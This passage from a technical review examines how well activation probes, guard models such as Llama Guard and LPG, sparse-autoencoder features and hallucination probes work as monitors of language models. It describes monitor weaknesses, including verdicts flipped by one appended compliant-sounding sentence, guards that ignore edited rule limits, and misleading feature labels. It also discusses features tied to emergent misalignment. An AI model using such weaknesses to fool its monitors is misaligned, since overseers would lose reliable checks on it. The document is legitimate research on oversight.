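score = f(rule) + g(scenario)

Then, whatever f and g are,

score(A, customer) + score(B, tax) = score(A, tax) + score(B, customer)

The left side is the total for the two violations, and the right side is the total for the two compliant cases. Since the totals are equal, no threshold can separate the violations from the compliant cases. To get all four right, a detector has to identify the type of record, look up its limit and compare the numbers. A linear probe can still succeed if the language model has already done this and stored the result in its activations.

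### Results on the crossed cases

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| ICS, calibrated on ordinary cases (three models) | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

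Guessing each of the four answers in a set by coin flip would get the whole set right 6.25 percent of the time. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. The other fast detectors received the rule and still did little better than chance.

The best probe was the one for Qwen3-8B. Probes trained the same way reached 0.616 on Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.50 on the 1B model, so larger models may store more of the relation between rule and scenario. Sadhu and colleagues ran ordinary detection on models of up to 72 billion parameters but ran the crossed test only on models of up to 8 billion, so their results don't show how a probe on a much larger model would do on the crossed test.

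The step-by-step judge's results show that the cases are solvable. To limit cost, the judge attempted only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one run. Its 74.4 percent is 29 of 39 sets, with a 95 percent interval from 59 to 85 percent. It also used far more computation than the judge that answered immediately, so the experiment can't show that written reasoning is necessary.

The two judge results suggest another explanation for the probes' failure. If the 8B model can't give the right verdict immediately, it may not have worked out the answer by the end of the case, and a probe can't find an answer the model hasn't computed. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could apply a probe after the model has reasoned through the case but before it writes a verdict. Either way, a monitor that reads the end of the case has a practical problem, because its score doesn't depend on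 the rule.

The crossed cases mostly require comparing numbers, which small models do poorly, but ICS also failed on cases of a different kind. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 conversations whose policies include exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. Sadhu and colleagues took pairs from it with identical conversations and different policies, and ICS scored 0.500. These policies are hard for much stronger systems too. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 systems in the original tests, listed exactly the violated rules in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3 percent when they interacted, and 12.9 percent when the policy used invented concepts.

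In these experiments, the language model reads about a bank's conduct and the probe scores what the model has read, so none of them concerns misbehavior by the model itself. The crossed test addresses the second of the five claims in the first section, whether the detector relied on the property in its name. Sadhu and colleagues did use ICS to choose among a model's own answers. On an instruction-following test, picking the highest-scoring of five answers raised the pass rate by 5.2 percentage points over a random pick. The score is therefore useful for ranking answers, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the bad ones.

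### Citing the right clause

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) describe Latent Policy Guard (LPG), which they designed for policies that change from one customer to the next. LPG receives a numbered list of rules along with the text to judge. It takes ten internal steps without writing anything, four about the user's intent and six about the policy. It then outputs either "safe" or a verdict that gives the violated rule as the reason, such as "unsafe, policy 3". Li and colleagues present the rule numbers as a way for operators and users to audit and contest decisions.

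Other guards tended to neglect the rules. In a preliminary test, researchers deleted the violated rule from the list, which should have changed the verdict to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained on custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64 percent, or 82 percent when it reasoned in writing first.

Sadhu and colleagues gave LPG a similar test with 200 violations from the crossed benchmark, placing the violated rule in a list with four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 cases as unsafe. When they deleted the violated rule, 44.5 percent of those verdicts changed to safe. When they instead replaced it with its counterpart, which permits the conduct, only 7.1 percent (13 verdicts) changed. Yet LPG identified the correct position of the violated rule 91 to 95 percent of the time, even after they shuffled the list or added more irrelevant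 rules.

In the example of the 400-day customer records, if the 90-day limit is policy 3, LPG would typically output "unsafe, policy 3", a convincing citation of the clause that applies. If someone edits that clause to allow 730 days, the verdict will usually still be "unsafe", so the limit in the cited clause has almost no effect on the decision.

The gap between 44.5 and 7.1 percent suggests that LPG's verdict often depends on whether the list contains a clause on the right subject, but hardly at all on what that clause permits. Training may have encouraged this. Whenever the correct label was "unsafe", Li and colleagues made sure the list contained the violated rule, so a model could do well by judging the text first and then finding the best-fitting clause. LPG also learned mainly from content moderation, so it might follow a changed rule more often when the change doesn't involve numbers.

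### Word counts, film reviews and random directions

If ICS doesn't use the rule, its accuracy must come from the scenario, and much simpler methods can exploit the scenario too. The word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.896 on the ordinary cases, and 0.931 without the rule. Sadhu and colleagues also took a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews and applied it unchanged to the compliance cases. It scored 0.914, apparently because accounts of wrongdoing resemble negative reviews.

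Before the experiments, the researchers decided that ICS would succeed only if it significantly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. ICS scored 0.952 on average, and the best baseline in each domain averaged 0.925. An earlier count of 13 was wrong because a software filter had dropped the film-review baseline and a rounding error in the significance threshold had let one domain pass.

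Random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.714 when Sadhu and colleagues gave them the same search as ICS, which tries 17 positions in the model and keeps the one that works best on validation data. The search raises their score above the 0.5 expected by chance. In a simplified example, a random direction has an AUROC of either 0.6 or 0.4 at each position, depending on which way it happens to point. The average is 0.5, but the best of 17 positions would almost always score 0.6. The correct comparison for ICS is therefore 0.714.

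The right reference value varies between experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested random directions at every layer without selecting the best, and their scores averaged close to 0.5 in all six models. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), random directions at a single layer scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on a small matched test, so a probe could score 0.9 there by luck. A developer has to measure the reference value with the same data and search as the detector.

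ICS does capture something beyond vocabulary. When Sadhu and colleagues removed everything they could predict from wording, sentiment, length and text entropy, ICS still scored 0.771, against 0.587 for random directions treated the same way. They also pooled eleven data sets on compliance and safety, holding out each in turn for testing. ICS and word counts tied at an average of 0.728, but when the compliance cases were held out, ICS scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523. The score probably reflects a general sense that something improper has happened.

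That general sense also depends on how the text ends. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end flipped the ICS result for 72.4 percent of the violations it had caught, compared with 3.4 percent for word counts. Adding a sentence at the beginning had little effect. When the text ended with the rule instead of the scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.668. An ICS alarm may therefore reflect the closing sentence rather than the company's conduct.

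### The same weakness in safety probes

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found a related failure in probes for harmful requests. Schwarz trained probes for five models in the usual way, on harmful requests and unrelated everyday ones. Their AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on broad test data to 0.701–0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analyzing it after an attack. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94 percent of the harmful requests in these pairs but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones.

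Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83 to 93 percent of cases. A single threshold can still fail to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, because the topic moves the score more than the harm does. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 8 on one topic, and 6 and 5 on another (invented figures). The harmful request scores higher both times, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 6 also blocks the legitimate one at 8.

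Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995, so the activations can support the distinction when the training data require it. But a word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so wording may account for much of the probes' success. Schwarz changed the request and kept the policy fixed. He describes his study and the one by Sadhu and colleagues as convergent evidence, not a direct replication.

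Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed earlier, in *False Sense of Security*, that probes for harmful prompts had learned how those prompts are typically phrased. They took sets of harmful prompts and replaced the harmful word in each while keeping the rest of the sentence, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had recognized nearly all the originals correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of the harmless versions. When a language model rephrased the harmless versions of two of the sets, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent.

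Some safety probes are less shallow. XSTest is a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful questions and harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes beat a text classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC for all four models tested. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-count baselines do well on some safety benchmarks but get much worse when the test prompts don't share keywords with the training data. But the probes that did well on XSTest still flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in another collection, OR-Bench.

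False-alarm rates also depend heavily on how a developer builds the probe and sets its threshold. On the harmless XSTest prompts, Wang and colleagues measured rates of 40 to 80 percent, while Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2 percent. Yet Schwarz's probes also blocked most of his matched legitimate requests, so a low false-alarm rate on one set of harmless prompts is weak evidence that a score measures harm.

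The most direct remedy is to train on cases in which only the rule changes. *SingGuard* (2026) trains a guard model by pairing the same content with different active rules and recomputing the label for each, so the model can't rely on a fixed association between content and label. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trains an image guard on similar pairs, and the guard followed changed policies better than existing models did. Probes for AI agents need such data too. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tries to catch an agent just before it leaks a secret, names as its next step a detector that can distinguish forbidden from permitted disclosures of the same value.

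## Sparse-autoencoder features: attributions tested by intervention

The inputs to most detectors are thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually, while the inputs to a detector built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are features with names. The names make the detector look more informative, but a name may not describe what activates the feature, and the feature may have no effect on the model's answer. For example, OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o while studying how narrow training on bad answers can make a model misbehave broadly. If a monitor displayed "misaligned persona: high" just before it blocked an answer, most readers would take that as the reason.

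### How features get their names

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strength z of each feature, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the activation x:

z = σ(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z · W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalizing or limiting the number of active features. This objective includes no term for human concepts or for what the model does next. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained typical SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs rebuild each activation of 2,304 numbers from 73,728 available features, of which between 80 and 320 are active on average.

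To name the features after they were learned, Korznikov and colleagues followed the usual method of collecting the passages where a feature is strongest and asking a language model for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model is given the description and predicts which of 100 other passages activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score. This tests whether the description predicts when the feature activates, without using the original model's output.

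*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels. Detecting a feature and steering with it use different weights, because the encoder determines when the feature fires and steering adds the decoder's direction.

A feature can therefore be good at one and bad at the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that fires on words like "primary". Turning it up made the model just repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". Other features steered the model fluently, even though their effect was hard to predict from the input words that activated them. The next section describes a feature that detects invented names but doesn't steer.

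### Dividing a score among features

When a detector combines many features, an attribution method divides its score among them. For a linear detector, the share of feature j is

share_j = w_j · (z_j − μ_j)

where w_j is the detector's weight, z_j is the feature's value in this text, and μ_j is a baseline, usually the feature's average over many texts. Here is an invented toxicity detector with three features:

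| Feature | Weight | Value here | Baseline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Second person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Polite closing | −1.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The score is 7 for this text and −1 for the baseline, and the shares add up to the difference of 8. The polite closing gets a share of 3 because it is missing from the text, though a display of active features would leave it out. Shares depend on the baseline the developer chose. With a baseline of zero, they would be 6, 1 and 0.

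The methods differ when the detector isn't linear. Suppose its score is the product of two features that both rise from 0 to 1. SHAP switches the features on in every order and averages what each one adds. The first one switched on adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each feature gets a share of 0.5. Integrated gradients adds up the detector's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the baseline, which also gives 0.5 each. Gradient times activation uses only the sensitivity at the end of the path. It gives each feature a share of 1, for a total of 2, although the score rose by only 1.

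### From the probe's score to the model's output

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such shares predict the effects of changing the features. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. A linear probe on the features at each sentence's last token correctly classified 76.1 percent of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

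For the main test, they kept the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5 percent of sentences. They computed SHAP shares in 2,000 new sentences, with the average of 100 training sentences as the baseline, and averaged each feature's shares. Then they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in

logit("wonderful") − logit("awful")

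at the last token. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word. The comparison was a run in which the SAE rebuilt the activation without any edit, so errors in rebuilding could not pass for effects of the feature.

The table gives rank correlations between attribution and effect, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The columns for direction account for whether a feature pushed toward "wonderful" or "awful", and the columns for size do not.

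| Features ranked by | Size, all tokens steered | Direction, all tokens steered | Size, last token steered | Direction, last token steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP share | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP predicted the size of an effect better, and the plain weights predicted its direction better. Only these two results stayed significant after correction for multiple tests, and both are weak. A rank correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the ranks, and 0.36 for about 13 percent.

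The shares explain why the probe fired, but the test measures GPT-2's own preference between two words. The shares are exact for a linear probe, yet they predicted little about the model. They also describe only the last token, while the main intervention changed every token. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether this mattered by steering the last token alone, and the figures hardly changed.

The reversed order may have more to do with the averaging than with SHAP itself. For a linear probe, the averaged share is

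w_j · (average of z_j in the new sentences − average of z_j in the baseline sentences)

Both averages come from random samples of the same reviews, so they should be nearly equal, and which one is larger depends mostly on the 100 sentences in the baseline. Averaging therefore loses the sign information that the weight keeps. SHAP's lead on size may also be partly an artifact, because its shares tend to be larger for features with large typical values, and Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened more strongly on those features.

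A trigger display explains one text at a time, so shares for single sentences are more relevant. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features one by one and compared the effects with each sentence's own shares. Among the features active in the sentence, the average correlation was 0.20 for the size of the effect and 0.14 for its direction. Single-sentence shares therefore carry a little information about direction that the averages lose.

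They also trained a small neural network as the probe, so that the attribution methods could disagree. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation still ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but none significantly predicted the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them describes the model correctly.

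In another test, the researchers edited sentences and checked whether SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, the AUROC was 0.792. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, close to chance, although GPT-2's preference moved the expected way in 77 percent of the pairs. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly. If so, an alarm that fires because something is missing will be especially hard to explain.

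### Attributing the model's own output

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid the detour through a probe. They take an answer that the model actually wrote and estimate how much less likely it would have been with a feature at its average level:

δ = −(g_t · d_i) · ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here a_t is the activation at token t, ā is the average activation, and d_i is the direction of feature i. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and its gradient g_t measures how the loss responds to small changes in the activation. The formula again multiplies a sensitivity by a departure from a baseline, but the sensitivity now comes from the model itself. The formula assumes that the effect grows linearly, so it can be inaccurate where the effect levels off.

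Researchers tested attribution on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. For each of 35 prompts, they subtracted each feature's attribution for an acceptable answer from its attribution for a misaligned one. They then averaged the differences across prompts and steered with each of the top 100 features. More of these features changed the rate of misaligned answers than did the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and an aligned one. Attribution is a good way to find candidates for intervention. Because the scores are averages over tokens and prompts, they identify features that matter for a behavior in general, not for a particular transcript.

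### Random features with good scores

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, SAE researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic labeling. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature with a sensible label may describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

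Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that detect each feature are random and fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

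They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several benchmarks. The probing test picks the single best feature for a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how well it classifies texts (guessing gives 0.50). The editing test copies feature values from one word to another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B:

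| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize the baselines as scoring 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse at editing, where the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73. Across all their models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

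The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it has plenty of room to learn. However, raising the requirement to 0.95 cuts that maximum to about 0.31, and the editing score still fell only to 0.68.

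The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for trigger scores because the encoder determines when a feature fires. Its probing score was clearly lower than the trained SAE's, but about 30 percent of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. A developer looking through such an SAE for a feature to use as a gate would find many with plausible names.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions. If real models are similar, safety monitors that use SAEs could miss the rare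 behavior they are often meant to detect.

### What defenders of SAEs reply

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives reasons to accept this reading. On the same kind of probing test, two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise somewhat. SAEs can also have similar benchmark scores even when they differ in quality. On synthetic data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on an easier probing test, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

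A second dispute is about control. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, found that SAEs steered worse than simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen replied that many of the features had poor labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They also removed features with little influence on the next word and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still worked better. Even features selected by label matching alone were surprisingly good at producing their labeled topics. But the method keeps only the 50 best matches from each collection of posts, so the result doesn't carry over to an average feature with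 an automatic label.

Other supporters make a smaller claim for SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, agrees with the view that they resemble clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, more than a method for finding the directions a model uses. A cluster can help spot suspicious text without being part of the mechanism that produces the next word. For detection alone, however, Chanin reports that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that plain logistic regression on the activations beat SAE-based probes when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data.

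### Comparing features at equal strength

The same features can describe an activation well in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues kept the SAE's decoder fixed and, using only features that were already active, searched for other feature strengths that rebuilt an activation at least as well as the encoder's. A gate based on one of these features could therefore get a different score from an equally accurate description of the same activation.

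Zhang and colleagues used the "is" or "are" task from the first section to test whether the alternatives also have different effects. They built alternatives whose interventions were as long as the encoder's at every token. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects still differed by 0.752 logits on average, and in 77 of 478 cases only one of the two interventions made the model switch. When they rescaled each alternative to disturb the model's next-word probabilities as much as the encoder's version did, the average difference fell to 0.028 logits and the number of disagreements fell to 8.

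Most of the original difference was therefore in strength. Vector length is a poor measure of strength because a model responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A named feature may also have a larger effect than a random direction of the same length just because the model is more sensitive to it, whether or not its name is right.

Matching the disturbance has its own weakness, because choosing the scale requires the outputs being tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the matching without the two answer words. With a simpler kind of alternative, the average difference for "is" and "are" in new Llama sentences rose only from 0.021 to 0.029 logits. For "himself" and "herself" in Gemma, agreement was worse when the matching left out the answer words than with no rescaling. They also warn that agreement with the encoder's version is not a test of faithfulness,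 because that version may be wrong too.

### What a label adds to a trigger score

The most powerful feature that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found has two quite different descriptions. GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as long political argumentation, including emotionally charged commentary. When the researchers turned the feature up, GPT-5 described the answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The feature raised misalignment by 53 percent in one case study and inappropriate validation of users' beliefs by 40 percent in another. A monitor that used the first description would report "political argumentation", and an operator might dismiss the alarm as irrelevant.

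Even a label based on steering can mislead, because turning a feature up and turning it down often have unequal effects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports features that restored good behavior in misaligned models when turned up. Turning many of the same features down in the original model had only limited success in making it misbehave. A low value on such a feature may therefore not have caused the misbehavior, even if raising it helps.

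A label adds a prediction about which texts will trigger the feature. If a gate fires on a feature labeled "requests for malware", a developer knows which counterfactual inputs to try first, such as a harmless question about antivirus software. An unnamed direction gives no such starting point. The label can also help an operator recognize a false alarm if the developer has tested the label on the kind of text the operator sees.

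The label doesn't show whether the answer depended on the feature. Testing that for an alarm labeled "misaligned persona" would require a replay like the one suggested for the Assistant Axis, with this feature returned to its usual level and another active feature as the control.

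## Hallucination probes: accurate detection with little influence on the answer

A hallucination is something a language model makes up, such as a citation to an article nobody wrote. Probes detect hallucinations well, so a model's activations must contain some sign that a name or date is invented. If that sign influenced the answer, we might expect the model to hedge or refuse more often than it does. Several experiments have tested this by pushing activations along the direction a probe detects. Many of the pushes had little effect, but this is weaker evidence against an influence than it first appears.

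### From invented names to token labels

Obeso and colleagues trained the token-by-token probe described in the first section on names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text. Claude 4 Sonnet checked each one against the web and marked it as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify, and the last two counted as hallucinated. Every token in a hallucinated phrase became a positive example, and all other tokens negative ones. The labels contain some noise. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure caught 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the correct entities it checked.

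Training minimizes a mixture of two errors:

loss = (1 − ω) · (token error) + ω · (phrase error)

The token error compares every token's score with its label, and tokens inside a checked phrase count ten times as much as others. The phrase error uses only the highest score in each phrase. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all tokens and later concentrates on the most informative one. Training the second version, the LoRA probe, also makes small changes to the language model, which improves detection but can alter what the model writes.

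The comparison methods use the model's own uncertainty. Semantic entropy, the most expensive, samples ten continuations, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 |
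| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 |

The probes' advantage is largest in long answers. On trivia questions, plain entropy scored higher than the linear probe for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.938 against 0.918). Even the LoRA probe missed 28 percent of the invented entities in long answers, at a threshold that flagged 10 percent of the correct ones.

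### What happens when the score triggers abstention

Obeso and colleagues also used the LoRA probe as a gate on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and said that it didn't know. For the 70B model, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9 to 50.4 percent, while the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1 to 19.1 percent. For every 1,000 questions, then:

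| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the gate | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The gate removed 83 percent of the wrong answers and 55 percent of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too high for practical use. A system could also revise the answer when the score is high, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) adds probes that grade corrections and retractions.

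The score causes the abstention, as in CAST, but it can't have caused the invented name it marks. A model computes a token's activation only after choosing that token, so a high score on a made-up surname comes after the choice. The score may still reflect something earlier that did affect the choice.

Another result suggests that much of the score doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for five models and tested each probe on text written by the other four. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probe's own model. A probe attached to Mistral has no access to the process that led Llama to invent a date, but it flags the date almost as well as Llama's own probe does. This may be partly because the models share many gaps in their knowledge. But if another model could have produced the same highlight by reading the finished text,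 the highlight is weak evidence about how the text was generated.

The models also made little use of this information when asked. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's long answer back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The replies distinguished hallucinated sentences from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68.

### The capital of Norlandia

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detected signal affects the answer. They asked the small chat model Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things. Yet a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. A single sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 22 fired on 88 percent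 of the invented things and none of the real ones.

Spelling may account for part of the difference. The length of a name's input vector, which is available before the model computes anything, was enough to classify 83 percent of the entities correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that one of their detectors also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This makes it less likely that the detector relies purely on a superficial cue, though obscure names may also be unusual strings.

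They built two directions for detecting invented entities. The first is the usual difference of means. The second comes from the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next token, which has one row per token. Adding a token's row to the activation makes that token more likely. The second direction is the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "Paris". Both directions separate invented from real entities almost perfectly.

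| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the difference-of-means direction | Fewer refusals and more made-up answers |
| Add the direction built from opening words | Made-up answers fall from about 70 to about 40 percent |
| Amplify the layer-22 feature up to 50 times | No change in refusals, two real answers lost |
| Switch off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separate the groups | No change |
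| Remove the detecting component | The next-token prediction stays almost the same |

In the first result, strengthening the signal for "this entity is invented" made the model less careful, contrary to what a developer might expect. This should worry anyone who plans to steer with a detector's direction. Galeone and colleagues suspect that the difference of means mostly captured how the prompts were structured.

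The removal result doesn't settle whether the detecting component influences the answer. When asked about Norlandia, the model gave about 99 percent probability to "Nor", the first piece of the name, and removing the component hardly changed this. But both "Norlandia is a fictional country" and a made-up answer about Norlandia's capital would start with "Nor". Full answers generated after the removal would have been better evidence.

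The random-direction controls are also incomplete. Galeone and colleagues planned to compare each push with 100 random directions and 10 pairs of irrelevant words, but they report these comparisons only for output format. For hallucination, they used 2,000 random directions to judge the signal's size. Invented and real entities lay 49.8 units apart along the detecting direction, 6.9 times the average gap along a random one. The signal is strong by this comparison, but the comparison doesn't show how often a random push would have changed the answers.

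The researchers think the pushes failed because the model's tendency to copy the name from the question overwhelms the signal. At the last layer, the rest of the activation is typically about 12 times as large as the detecting component. But the detecting component is fairly large compared with the component along a random direction, which in 2,304 dimensions would typically be only about 1/48 of the activation's length. The researchers' own experiment on format also shows that much smaller components can control an output.

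### One direction that detects and controls

When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma always puts the output in a code fence (three backticks) unless instructed not to. The format direction is the matrix row for an opening brace minus the row for the fence. An activation's position along this direction shows whether the model is about to write the brace or the fence. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every answer and left the content correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 irrelevant word pairs had any effect.

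The push was small, at 0.6 percent of the activation's length according to the paper, or about 5 percent if the length given in its appendix is right. The researchers got the same result when they copied activations at these layers from a run with clean JSON into a run that would have used a fence. The fence disappeared in all ten trials.

This is the strongest kind of evidence for the fourth claim in the first section, that behavior depends on the scored quantity. But the success is partly built in. The direction is the difference between the rows for the two tokens the model chooses between, so adding it near the output naturally favors the brace. When Galeone and colleagues instead built a direction from the activations of fenced and unfenced runs, it was almost at right angles to the one that works. So even for format, a detector trained in the usual way would not have identified the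 steering direction.

Refusing to name Norlandia's capital requires the model to identify the place as unfamiliar and then express this in one of many possible ways, rather than choose between two tokens.

### A cosine of 0.12

Galeone and colleagues wanted to measure how far apart detecting and refusing are. They built a refusal direction from opening words too, and compared it with the detecting direction:

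| Direction | Words it makes more likely | Words it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusing | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. This is about six times the chance level of 1/√2304, or 0.02, but far from the cosine of 1 between identical directions. The difference-of-means detector had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

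The word lists alone could account for most of the 0.12. "I" is on the first side of both lists and "The" is on the second side of both, which pulls the directions together. "It" is on opposite sides and pushes them apart. For a rough estimate, suppose that all the rows are equally long and at right angles to one another. Each shared word then contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05, and

cosine = (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

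The 0.4 and 0.5 are the squared lengths of the two directions. Real rows differ in length and are related to one another, so only a calculation that excludes the shared words could settle the question.

The overlap also weakens Galeone and colleagues' argument that agreement between models is evidence against an artifact of word choice. Across four models, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and for Gemma it was practically the same before and after chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200). The paper used the same lists for every model, so the overlap would raise the cosine each time. Removing the overlap would probably bring the two directions even closer to a right angle, which would support the paper's main point that detecting and refusing are far apart.

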